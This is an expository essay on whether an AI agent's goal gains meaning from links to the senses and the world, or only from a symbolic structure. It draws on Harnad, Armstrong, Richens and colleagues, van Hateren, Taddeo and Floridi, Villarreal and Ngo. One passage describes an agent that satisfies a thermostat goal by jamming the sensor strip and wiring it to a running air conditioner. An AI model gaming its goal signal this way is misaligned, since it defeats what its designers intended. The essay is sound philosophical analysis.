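# Whether a goal tied to the senses or the world means more than a goal that is only a symbol

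## Goals, symbols and the kinds of grounding

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its designer has to put that goal into a form the program can compute with. Artificial intelligence researchers and philosophers of mind have long asked how such a form comes to stand for anything, a problem they call symbol grounding.

An agent instructed to "make paperclips" might have a line of code that sets it to maximise the count of PAPERCLIP. If a programmer replaced every PAPERCLIP with G0037, the program would make the same comparisons and arrive at the same plans, so long as no other part of it depends on the spelling. The only loss would be that a person reading the code could no longer tell from the name that the goal concerns paperclips.

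In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who named a data structure GOAL, or a main loop UNDERSTAND, and then took the name as evidence that the program had goals or understood anything. He advised them to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sharpened the test in *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that once the suggestive English names are deleted, a stranger with only the scrambled program could not recover them, or even work out whether G0037 stood for paperclips or hamburgers. Such a token is a bare symbol. It names a goal, but only an outside interpreter connects it to other concepts, to the senses or to the world.

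### What surrounds the token

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips may also acquire wire and electricity, but only as means to that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any final goal could be combined with more or less any level of intelligence, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

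Designers often state a final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here the number could simply be how many paperclips exist at the end of the year. The agent then scores each action *a* by averaging over the outcomes *o* it might lead to, weighting each by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose one action is certain to yield 100 paperclips, while another has an even chance of yielding 300 or none. The expected numbers are 100 and 150, so the agent chooses the second action. The calculation would be the same if the paperclips were called something else.

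The counts come from the agent's world model, its internal account of what exists and how it behaves. The kinds of things and features that a world model can represent make up its ontology. One model might include desks, wire and paperclips, while another might include only particles and forces and so have no entry for paperclips that the utility function could count. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that an agent able to replace its ontology can end up with a goal that has no clear definition in the new one.

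A difficulty arises even before any replacement, because an agent that learns its world model does not have one yet when the designer writes the goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) accepts as an unavoidable complication that the designer's specification has to match objects in a model the agent will build later. The goal therefore starts as a symbol, and something must then attach it to those objects.

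### Harnad's problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He was asking about theories of the mind, but the question also applies fairly easily to the goals of machines.

His target was the symbol system, which he defined fairly strictly. It consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, also made of tokens, combine and recombine these tokens purely by shape, and a reader can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something. A thermostat does not qualify because, although one can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", no part of it encodes that rule. The paperclip program is a symbol system by this definition,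 since its rule is written in its code.

Harnad borrowed one example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese questions by carrying out a computer program's rules by hand. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but Searle, who knows no Chinese, would not understand them. Harnad uses the case only to show that the meaning of the symbols in the room comes from the person reading them, as it does with a book. Searle wanted to show something about understanding, while Harnad asks how symbols could be meaningful at all, whether or not the system that contains them understands anything.

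Harnad gives two versions of an example in which someone has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. In the first, the person is learning Chinese as a second language. Harnad calls this merely difficult, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it. But they already have a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world their texts describe. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and it is the version that resembles a purely symbolic machine. In a later comment, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad allows that definitions can pass grounding from some words to others, and that language gets much of its power this way, but says the process "cannot be indirect all the way down".

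Getting out of the circle may not take much. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, the undeciphered Minoan script. By itself it is nearly useless. A short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable, even though the short text holds only a tiny fraction of the information. A key that turned a random string of the same length into truths about the world would have to be enormous, because the key itself would have to contain those truths. The encyclopaedia differs from the random string because its author's words were connected to the world, and the pattern of the marks preserves a trace of that connection.

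*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines grounding as a process in which an agent updates its world model by experiencing the contexts where a symbol is relevant, with the agent's goals determining what counts as relevant. This is a reasonable account of how an agent might learn the word "wire". It helps less with G0037, because the goal that is supposed to guide the grounding itself needs to be grounded.

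### Structural, sensory and world-linked grounding

Grounding is whatever ties a symbol to what it is about, so that its meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. People who accept this definition still disagree about what the tie is. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found five notions in the literature. One concerns how speakers reach a shared understanding, and another concerns how a system looks up stored facts. The other three, which they call relational, sensorimotor and referential, correspond to structural, sensory and world-linked grounding. Each of these three implies a different version of the paperclip goal.

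Structural grounding ties a symbol to many other symbols. The goal becomes "A PAPERCLIP is a FASTENER made of bent WIRE. It holds SHEETS of PAPER together without piercing them, and it costs less than a STAPLER. Make more PAPERCLIPS." A programmer can still replace every word with a code, but each code now has a different place in a pattern. Exchanging the paperclip code with the stapler code throughout the definition would change what the pattern describes.

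A few formulas can fit many different situations, which readers easily miss because they fill the gaps using the symbols' names. Armstrong gives two examples in *some thoughts on frames, grounding symbols, and Cyc*. In the first, a man is alive and a gun is unloaded at time 0. The gun becomes loaded at time 1, and if it is loaded at time 2, the man is dead at time 3. It seems obvious that he dies. In the second, a woman is happy and nobody surprises her on day 0. Somebody surprises her on day 1, and if somebody surprises her on day 2, she is unhappy on day 3. It seems obvious that she stays happy. Yet the two sets of formulas are identical except for the names. Readers supply the missing premise that guns stay loaded and surprises wear off. If we add a formula saying that whatever is loaded at one moment is still loaded at the next, the symbols can no longer describe surprises. Armstrong's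 point is that each such addition leaves fewer things in the world that the symbols could mean.

Sensory grounding connects a symbol to sensory input through learning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains it with the word "chair", whose meaning for people includes what chairs look like, how the body fits into one and the relief of sitting down after hours of standing. For the agent, G0037 becomes the label that a trained network gives to a certain kind of camera image, and the goal is to make things that the network will label G0037.

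In Harnad's proposed solution, a system would learn to detect the features that separate horses from everything it might confuse with a horse, and would do the same for stripes. It could then define "zebra" by combining "horse" and "stripes". The new symbol would inherit its grounding from the old ones, so the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. An agent could likewise define "paperclip" using grounded symbols for wire, bending and paper, without ever having seen a paperclip. It matters that the system learns these connections. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, had sensors, moved about and made plans from a model of its surroundings. Nunes and Antunes still attribute the meanings of its symbols to its programmers, because people had specified by hand how the symbols related to what it sensed.

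World-linked grounding requires a reliable causal or historical connection to things outside the agent. A goal grounded this way is to make more of whatever kind of thing a certain internal state was shaped in training to track. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, requires that the state carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and that a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, so it cannot misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both. Evolution selected them because they respond to edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there. An internal state for paperclips would likewise have to be capable of error.

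If a good photograph of a paperclip is labeled a paperclip, it satisfies the sensory goal as written, but it is a false alarm under the world-linked goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more general point that tying a word to a sensory image connects two representations inside the same system, which doesn't explain how the image came to be about anything.

They classify Harnad's solution as sensory and criticize it for that, which seems a little unfair to him. His 1990 paper describes the link from detectors to objects as causal and as the result of a history of interacting with those objects, so it already includes much of the world-linked account. He also does not think that pictures are enough. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that training a model on images as well as text only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image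 one.

### Three questions about a "more meaningful" goal

Someone who calls a grounded goal more meaningful than G0037 might mean that it is about something for the agent itself, without anyone interpreting it. They might instead mean that it is about what the designer meant, or that it yields an answer in situations nobody foresaw and keeps yielding the right one as the agent's beliefs change. People easily confuse these claims, and settling one need not settle the others.

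A stock-control database has a field called PAPERCLIP. The field is about paperclips, as its designer intended, and the warehouse relies on it, but it has no meaning for the database itself. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, has no objection to this. Ungrounded symbols serve people well because the people who use them connect them to the things they stand for. The problem arises when a program has to act without people to make that connection.

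In the reverse case, a goal is about something for the agent, but not what the designer meant. Armstrong's *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* gives the example of a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output tracks both cats and blackness. By Armstrong's test, a variable stands for whatever it lets one predict across a stated range of environments, so the output is a symbol for both. There is no answer to which of the two it "really" means until the network meets a white cat or a black dog. An agent that had seen only shiny paperclips among dull objects would be in the same position. In a summary of their paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest that if language models have internal states with content, that content may not match human concepts at all. Hibbard raises a milder version of the worry in *Ethical Artificial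 Intelligence* (2014). A utility function that the agent computes from its world model only approximates the one its designers intended, and every error in the model carries over into it.

Being able to decide what counts as a paperclip is also different from knowing what the word means. A rule that counts anything with stock code 4471 as a paperclip decides every case, however strange, even if its token for paperclips is an arbitrary string such as G0037. A stationery clerk knows what paperclips are and means the same thing by the word as the designer does, but may have no ready answer when asked whether a metre-long plastic clip or a simulated one counts. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a car in a slightly different colour, which is plainly still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it is "really not clear what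 to do".

Harnad would resist fully separating what a goal means to an agent from how the agent behaves. His 1993 paper describes a program that seems to know a lot about a room, until it behaves as if everything in the room stops existing when one leaves. Observers had read more into its symbols than the few cases they had checked could support. Harnad suspects that such failures will recur as long as the symbols are ungrounded, however many sentences anyone adds. If he is right, whether a goal is about anything for the agent affects how the agent will act in a new situation, but doesn't fully determine it.

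There are four competing views of what a goal needs. The first is that links to the senses and the world give a goal its meaning, and that a token without them is only a label for somebody else's purpose. The second is that a rich enough structure of concepts can also give a goal meaning, because so little in the world would fit the whole structure. The third is that a goal needs no meaning beyond the behaviour it produces, so a bare symbol like G0037 is as good a goal as any if the agent reliably acts on it. The fourth is that no way of stating a goal fixes it permanently, and that an agent must reinterpret every goal as its understanding grows.

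## The view that links to the senses and the world give a goal its meaning

On this view, PAPERCLIP becomes a goal about paperclips when something in the agent connects it to paperclips. *What General Intelligence Requires* states that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if its representations connect only to one another and to nothing physical or experienced. Such an agent could plan flawlessly to increase G0037, yet nothing in it would make G0037 mean paperclips rather than hamburgers.

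The link to the world does not have to run through a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) requires only consistent causal ties to things outside the symbols, and it counts a program that exchanges signals with a purely digital environment as an agent. By that standard, a program that tidies a file system could have a grounded goal about files. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) says grounding includes perception, reliable information from the world, and membership of a community whose members ask each other for reasons. Other members would usually correct someone who called a hairpin a paperclip, for example.

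### Harnad's route from the senses to symbols

Harnad's proposal starts from two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identifying means giving the same name to every input in a class. A system can discriminate between two inputs without being able to identify either.

Harnad assigns a different kind of internal representation to each ability. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of the pattern a thing casts on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. The system can compare two of these copies by laying one over the other, but this doesn't help with naming, because there are too many copies and they blend into each other, with no visible line between horses and mules. Naming requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the distinguishing features. He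 suggests that a neural network could find these features by trying out names and receiving feedback.

In Harnad's account, an icon of a horse no more means a horse than a camera's image does, and a set of named detectors is "just an inert taxonomy". The names gain meaning when they combine by rule into statements about which things belong to which categories, as in his definition of a zebra as a horse with stripes.

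That last step matters more for goals than for most symbols, because a goal is largely about things that do not exist yet. Next year's paperclips cannot affect today's agent, but the agent can have had contact with the ingredients and have a rule for combining them. *What General Intelligence Requires* mentions China Miéville's novel *Embassytown*, whose aliens speak a language that can describe only real states of the world, so they have no fiction or metaphor. They would presumably also struggle to state a goal about something that does not exist yet.

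Harnad allows that the sensory features can be wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which is also shiny and yellow. They now need new features to tell the two apart, but "gold" is still the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. Harnad thinks this would hold even if every early sample had been fool's gold. An agent that had learned to spot paperclips by their shine could similarly stop relying on shine and keep its goal. This result is attractive, but it assumes that the person or agent was already trying to pick out the right thing. A detector for shiny yellow things does not have gold as its target unless something else about the system makes gold the target.

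Harnad proposes a formal test and a behavioural test for whether a system's symbols are grounded. The formal test requires the symbols to combine systematically, and the behavioural test requires the system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. If it can, its own abilities fix the interpretation, and no reader has to supply one. He concedes that this would not guarantee subjective meaning, but thinks it is "as close as we can ever hope to get". The behavioural test is very demanding, and it gives no partial score to a system that can identify most paperclips in most warehouses.

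### Prediction as a measure of grounding

Armstrong does score such systems. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he complains that people have argued about how symbols could in theory be grounded, when they could have been asking how well a particular symbol is grounded for a particular concept. He defines a variable *X* inside the agent as a symbol for a feature *x* of the world, within a set *E* of environments, if knowing *X* lets one predict *x* well in those environments.

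He proposes measuring this by mutual information or conditional entropy. The entropy *H(x)* is one's uncertainty about the feature, in bits. The conditional entropy *H(x | X)* is the uncertainty that remains after looking at the variable, and mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X)$$

Take a thermostat in a room that is hot or cold with equal chance, so that *H(x)* is 1 bit. A reading that always agrees with the room leaves no uncertainty and carries the full bit. If the reading agrees 90% of the time, whichever state the room is in, the remaining uncertainty is

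$$H(x \mid X) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and the reading carries about 0.53 bits. Being right nine times out of ten is worth only about half as much as being right always, because nobody can tell which readings are the bad ones. If an adversary has made the reading random, it carries 0 bits.

Armstrong includes *E* because people arguing about understanding tend to have different cases in mind. One person says that a thermostat's state is about temperature and describes a case where the two agree. Another describes a case where they differ and concludes that the thermostat never really understood temperature. Both can be right about their own cases. We can say whether the thermostat's symbol is grounded only after specifying the environments, and the answer is then a matter of degree.

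Suppose that on one day in five the thermometer sits in direct sunlight and reads "hot" whether the room is hot or cold. The reading still agrees with the room 90% of the time, but now only "hot" readings can be wrong, and the mutual information between the reading and the room's temperature is about 0.61 bits. The reading carries about 0.97 bits about whether current is flowing in the wire from the thermometer, which is all there is to know about the current. Armstrong concludes that once sunlight and faulty wiring are possible, it is better to say that the thermostat measures current. In a laboratory where current and temperature always move together, there is no reason to prefer saying that it measures one rather than the other.

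He compares the thermostat with a person who badly wants to report the right temperature and can use instruments, and with an idealised superintelligent robot that has the same aim. They separate as the environments widen:

| Environments | Thermostat | Motivated person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow laboratory conditions | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Ordinary life | Fails if the sun hits the thermometer or someone swaps the wire | Accurate | Accurate, probably more precise |
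| A rather dim adversary | Fails | Mostly protects the measurement | Protects the measurement |
| A very intelligent adversary | Fails | Loses track of the temperature | Stays close to it |
| All possible environments | Fails | Fails | Fails in some |

The person does better than the thermostat because a person can notice the sunlight and move the thermometer into the shade. A person fooled by a clever adversary might also recover after hearing how the trick worked, but an explanation would not help the thermostat. If the adversary were clever enough, the person could not follow the explanation, and Armstrong is willing to say that people may not truly understand temperature at that point. The robot also has limits, since any computable agent will fail in some contrived environments.

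He also considers the feeling that "this feels hot here". It predicts temperature badly almost everywhere, because a fever, a fit of anger or coming in from the cold can distort it. Yet the concept of temperature grew out of that feeling. This is a slight problem for the view that the original sensory tie keeps a concept meaningful, because people kept the concept of temperature and largely replaced the tie.

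Mutual information does not distinguish a reading that is always right from one that is always wrong, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse it. Both readings carry 1 bit, but the difference matters when *X* is part of a goal, since a thermostat acting on the wrong reading would heat a hot room. A variable that predicts temperature therefore carries information about it, but prediction does not establish which of the variable's values stands for "hot". That has to come from how the agent uses the variable, or from the history of selection that Coelho Mollo and Millière require.

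The other difficulty is that mutual information requires probabilities, which a set of environments does not include. If an adversary scrambles the reading on one day in a hundred, the average mutual information falls only to about 0.95 bits. The thermostat still looks excellent by this measure, even though its reading is worthless on the day someone has a reason to tamper with it.

Armstrong's Linear A encyclopaedia helps to show what a link contributes. The short bilingual text does not change the amount of information in the encyclopaedia, as measured by entropy, but it lets the reader use the encyclopaedia to learn about the world. In his notation, the Minoan writer has a map from features of the world to Linear A words, and the English reader has a map from those features to English words. The bilingual text lets the reader pass from one vocabulary to the other because both maps start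 from the same world. The text does not itself ground the words. A programmer's comment that G0037 means "paperclip" likewise helps other programmers, who already have a map, but not an agent without one.

Armstrong treats what another agent's symbols track as a messy empirical question. For example, if two people are estimating how many others are in a room, each should trust the other's number when only the other is inside. He also allows a symbol to be well grounded in an observer's model of an agent even when the agent has no such symbol. If a man feels fear and disgust together only when he is cold, an observer can treat the combination as "cold" and use it correctly to predict the temperature.

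This is useful to the observer, but it raises Harnad's question again, because in these examples an outside interpreter looks at *X* and predicts *x*. The correlation would exist without the interpreter, but a correlation isn't enough to make something a goal, since smoke correlates with fire and has no goals.

### Does competence require a link?

A defender of the view can reply that an agent must use such links itself to achieve much. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is to reach certain states, and may involve a sequence of up to *n* steps, alternatives, or both. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success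 is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The theorem is that the behaviour of any such agent fixes an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of this estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways. Suppose a wire sometimes snaps when the agent bends it, and the agent is asked to produce either at most 20 snaps in 100 bends or more than 20. A competent agent will pursue the likelier outcome, so its choice is evidence of how often wires snap. Changing the threshold narrows the estimate. The result holds whatever the agent's training or architecture.

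With δ at 0.1 and goals 101 steps deep, the error bound for an event with an even chance is about 0.075, which is fairly tight. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be very competent and know almost nothing about rare events, which tend to be the source of unforeseen situations. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such estimate can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next state. A simple thermostat is close to being such an agent.

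Later work has made the setting less artificial. In the 2025 theorem, the agent is told which task it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes that label, so the agent sees only its own history, and its memory must hold whatever it has learned about the world. The same paper cites a 2024 result by Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that copes with many different interventions on its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. This result fits Armstrong's widening environments rather well.

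These are strong results about world models, but they establish less about goals. The procedure for recovering the model takes the agent's goals as input, already defined as sets of environment states, so it doesn't explain what makes a goal about those states, which is the question in dispute.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove instead that whenever an agent keeps a situation within a set of good states, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as sensory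 input arrives.

The theorem applies very widely, but the model may be trivial, and the observer chooses which states count as good. The beliefs and norms "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". Virgo and colleagues insist that the choice is not arbitrary, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Still, the theorem is about when an outside observer's interpretation is permissible, and a grounded goal was supposed to have meaning without an outside interpreter.

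### Scoring a link on several criteria

If a system can have prediction, competence or independence from an interpreter without having the others, a single verdict of "grounded" doesn't show which of them it has. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes replacing that verdict with a profile. Its running example is a kitchen robot that is told "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". Before scoring the robot, an evaluator has to declare the context, the kind of meaning being assessed, the disturbances the robot should withstand and the range of kitchens it will face. The evaluator then checks five criteria.

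Authenticity concerns where words are connected to things. In the weak form, the mechanisms that connect them run inside the robot, though a designer may have fixed their content. In the strong form, the robot also acquired these mechanisms through learning or evolution relevant to the task. Preservation concerns single words, for instance whether "red" still refers to red things under a different lamp.

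Faithfulness has two parts. The correlational part requires that the whole command lead to the mug the speaker meant. The etiological part, which concerns causes and history, requires that the robot have an internal mechanism that it acquired because the mechanism improved success, and that still contributes to success. Switching the mechanism off tests its contribution. If the robot fetches the right mug 90 times in 100 with the mechanism and 40 times in 100 without it, the average causal effect is 0.5.

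Robustness requires that small disturbances, such as a typing error or a slightly different camera angle, change the meaning only slightly. Compositionality requires the parts to combine systematically, so a robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" should understand "the red mug behind the bowl" in a kitchen it has never seen.

Real designs would pass some of these tests and fail others. A lookup table can get every command right without having learned anything. A hand-written logical system combines terms perfectly within its grammar, but one wrong letter turns "cat" into "car", and the system can't interpret "quantum bachelor" unless somebody adds a rule. Learning from contact with things does well on causal history and works for cats and mugs. It helps much less with justice or dragons, and many of the goals people might want to give an agent are abstract, as justice is.

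Quigley and Maynard have so far mostly specified the framework, leaving its application to particular models for later. But it separates two questions about the paperclip goal. Preservation and correlational faithfulness test whether the goal is about what its designer meant, because an evaluator scores them against an intended interpretation. Authenticity and causal history bear on whether the goal is about anything for the agent.

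### Is a causal link enough?

Some critics think that even a good causal link is not enough to give a symbol meaning. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, van Hateren (2015) accepts that sensors and motors causally connect a robot's symbols to its surroundings, but denies that this produces aboutness, the property of standing for something else. A symbol can be mistaken, or be about something abstract or nonexistent, such as a unicorn, whereas an ordinary physical connection cannot.

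His alternative comes from biology. An organism has a true fitness, its expected rate of reproduction, which depends on its surroundings and its own condition. It also makes an internal estimate of that fitness, spread through its physiology. The organism changes little when this estimate is high, and makes wider random changes to its structure or behaviour when it is low. Most of these changes do harm, but the few that help can multiply exponentially.

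The estimate is not directly connected to true fitness and can be wrong, but it stays roughly accurate because lineages with very poor estimates die out. Van Hateren takes this to be the origin of all aboutness. The estimate is about fitness, and its components get their reference from it. An internal factor for danger is about danger because it helps to estimate fitness, and it can include things that are harmless or do not exist.

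This creates problems for the paperclip agent. Suppose an experimenter breeds robots and lets the fastest ones have the most offspring. Speed is then the experimenter's goal, and the robots' symbols "remain parasitic on human goals". One could give the robots an internal estimate of speed in place of the fitness estimate. But reproduction would still decide which robots persist, so the estimate would no longer be about what constrains it. van Hateren also expects that such an estimate would drift towards serving reproduction, and faster in more intelligent agents, unless someone could isolate it from the rest of the changing agent. Robots that reproduced by themselves would have goals of their own, but he advises against building them because they would occasionally become a plague.

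Van Hateren has run evolutionary simulations in which the loop helps agents adapt. These are not evidence for his philosophical claim that the loop creates aboutness. His estimate differs from a bare causal connection in having a history of selection and the possibility of error, but both can come from something simpler than his loop. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training can supply them by keeping an internal state because it tracks paperclips. Van Hateren could still object that the success was the trainer's and that nothing was at stake for the network.

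### The designer's part in the meaning

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi turn this worry about the trainer into a formal requirement called the zero semantical commitment condition. In a solution to the grounding problem, the agent may not start with built-in meaningful resources, and nobody who already understands meanings may upload them from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, as long as none comes with meaning attached.

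Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to Harnad's proposal by imagining an agent called PERC, with a video camera and neural networks, which is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If the networks learn under supervision, someone has chosen the training examples and is correcting the answers. Unsupervised learning still requires someone to build in biases and feature detectors, and to check afterwards whether the groupings make sense. Letting one horse stand for all horses does not help either, because the image does not determine whether it does so by having four legs or by being white. Taddeo and Floridi examine eight proposed solutions and find that all break the condition.

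They then proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, but Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that it also fails the condition.

A requirement that nothing satisfies may be too strict. Even people do not start from nothing, since evolution gave them feature detectors and their parents correct them when they call a cow a horse. Quigley and Maynard still count human language as authentic in the strong sense, because each speaker acquired the mechanisms behind it through development and feedback. By the same standard, they count a robot that learns through reinforcement to connect "cup" with graspable cylinders, but not a planner with a hand-written dictionary. Choosing what a robot is trained on differs from writing its definitions only in degree, and a designer who controls every example and correction comes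 close to writing the dictionary. The difference is still reason enough not to conclude that all trained grounding is fake.

The condition creates another problem when the symbol is a goal. A designer who wants paperclips has to influence what the agent's goal is about, which the condition forbids. An agent that met the condition would develop its meanings from scratch, and only by luck would any of them concern paperclips.

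## The view that a rich enough structure of concepts gives a goal its meaning

On the structural view, a designer can give G0037 meaning without connecting it to a camera, by writing a longer definition that relates it to other symbols. A symbol with no such relations could stand for anything, and rules linking it to other symbols narrow the possibilities. Thousands of rules involving thousands of other symbols would leave very few, perhaps only one.

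Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose G0037 might mean any of a million kinds of thing, and each rule in its definition is true of about half the kinds that the earlier rules left. Ten rules leave about a thousand kinds, and twenty leave about one. Real rules overlap a lot, so twenty would not be enough, but the definition could include many more true rules about paperclips.

### How rules exclude meanings

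Armstrong's stories about the loaded gun and the surprised woman are this argument in miniature. Write *X* for "the gun is loaded" or "somebody surprises her", and *Y* for "he is alive" or "she is happy". Both stories then consist of the same four formulas:

$$Y(0),\quad \neg X(0),\quad X(1),\quad X(2)\rightarrow\neg Y(3)$$

The formulas involve five yes-or-no facts, which could combine in 32 ways, but they allow only three. Either *X* holds at time 2 and *Y* fails at time 3, or *X* has lapsed by time 2 and *Y* can go either way. Adding that *X* persists from time 1 to time 2 leaves one history, in which the man is dead. Adding that *X* lapses leaves two, because no formula implies that a woman whom nobody surprises stays happy.

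More importantly here, a general rule that *X* persists from each moment to the next also narrows what *X* could mean. It rules out happiness, hunger and rain as well as surprises, because none of them lasts forever, but *X* could still mean being dead.

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an event leaves unchanged. One reader objected that Armstrong's system was incomplete only because he had arbitrarily left rules out. Armstrong agreed that a model needs all the rules, but replied that in the real world nobody can include them all. Planning researchers have a standard formal solution, which gives each changeable fact a single rule for when it will hold next. For example, a gun will be loaded at the next moment if somebody loads it now, or if it is already loaded and nobody fires or unloads it. This saves a lot of computation, but somebody still has to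 list every way a gun can become unloaded.

A large enough set of rules about paperclips will probably be true of nothing if every rule has to hold exactly, because some rule will have an exception. Even "the dead stay dead" fails when a doctor restarts someone's heart. If the rules only have to hold approximately, several things may fit them about equally well. Armstrong accepts that formal systems may track real concepts only within the usual bounds of human experience, which is a problem for a goal that is supposed to guide an agent beyond those bounds.

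### Armstrong's suggestion about Cyc

Cyc is a project to write down common sense as formal statements, for example that all trees are plants, or that Bill Clinton belongs to the collection of US presidents. Armstrong thinks nobody is likely to build an AI this way, but that the statements might help train an existing one. The sentence "Bill Clinton was stuck up a tree" could mean almost anything to a program that has nothing else. If the program also had some grounded symbols, all of Cyc and the internet, few interpretations would still fit. Cyc may have an advantage over an encyclopaedia because it includes things too obvious for most writers to mention.

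Armstrong's main question was whether the same method could fix the meaning of "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life". He did not think it was likely to work, but thought it might be worth investigating. His doubt seems especially reasonable for that phrase, because people mostly agree about trees, so their statements about trees fit together, but they contradict each other about what makes a life worthwhile. He also included some grounded symbols from the start, so he was not relying on structure alone.

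### A goal as one sign among many

Nicolas Villarreal reached a version of the structural view through semiotics, the study of signs. A sign pairs a signifier, such as a word, with what it signifies. In *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2024), published on his blog *Pre-History of an Encounter*, he argues that a goal is a sign, and that a sign has meaning only by contrast with other signs. If an agent could not distinguish the state it wanted from any other, it would have no reason to act, because its goal would already count as achieved. The paperclip goal needs at least a contrast between having more paperclips later and having the same number or fewer.

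Villarreal calls a set of signs that divides up some phenomenon a first-order code. Higher-order codes relate signs to other signs. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with heat and switches a cooling circuit on or off. He places the thermostat's goal in this connection between the strip's bending and the circuit's state. He gives a similar account of an agent that learns to find yellow cheese in a maze and then chases other yellow things. The agent has related a sign for yellowness to a sign for a high score, and the combination has become its goal.

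In a later essay, *Galatea and the windup toy*, Villarreal returns to the thermostat to show what can go wrong when a goal loses such relations. Suppose an agent's goal is only "metal bent and cooling on". The agent can achieve it by screwing the strip into a bent position and attaching it to an air conditioner that is already running, but the bend then no longer stands for heat. He calls this sign function collapse, in which a sign defined through other signs becomes a direct name for one particular thing.

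This is fairly good evidence that relations affect what a goal requires, but weaker evidence that relations between symbols are enough, because the jammed thermostat has lost its connection to temperature, which is not a symbol. Villarreal does not rely on structure alone, since he lets first-order signs stand for things directly. He also adds a third component to the sign, an operator that connects signifiers to what they signify. If a restaurant numbers its dishes, the operator is the rule for matching each number to a dish. Without that rule, someone with complete lists of the numbers and the dishes cannot tell which number is the soup.

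He also cites language models, arguing that their output could be meaningful to human readers only if words get their meaning from their relations to other words. But the readers already know what the words refer to, so this doesn't show that those relations alone would give the words meaning for the model. His larger conclusion is that a goal's meaning must shift as the agent's knowledge grows, which would make structural grounding a poor choice for anyone who wanted a fixed goal.

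### A goal as a model of the wanted world

Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, proposes putting the structure into the goal itself by replacing the utility function with a goal-model. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he does not know what a world model is.

The idea comes from predictive processing, a theory that treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict observations, while goals mainly "predict" the agent's own actions. Because the two have the same form, one can ask how far apart a belief and a goal are and whether the agent is moving from one towards the other. Ngo thinks neither question makes sense for a utility function.

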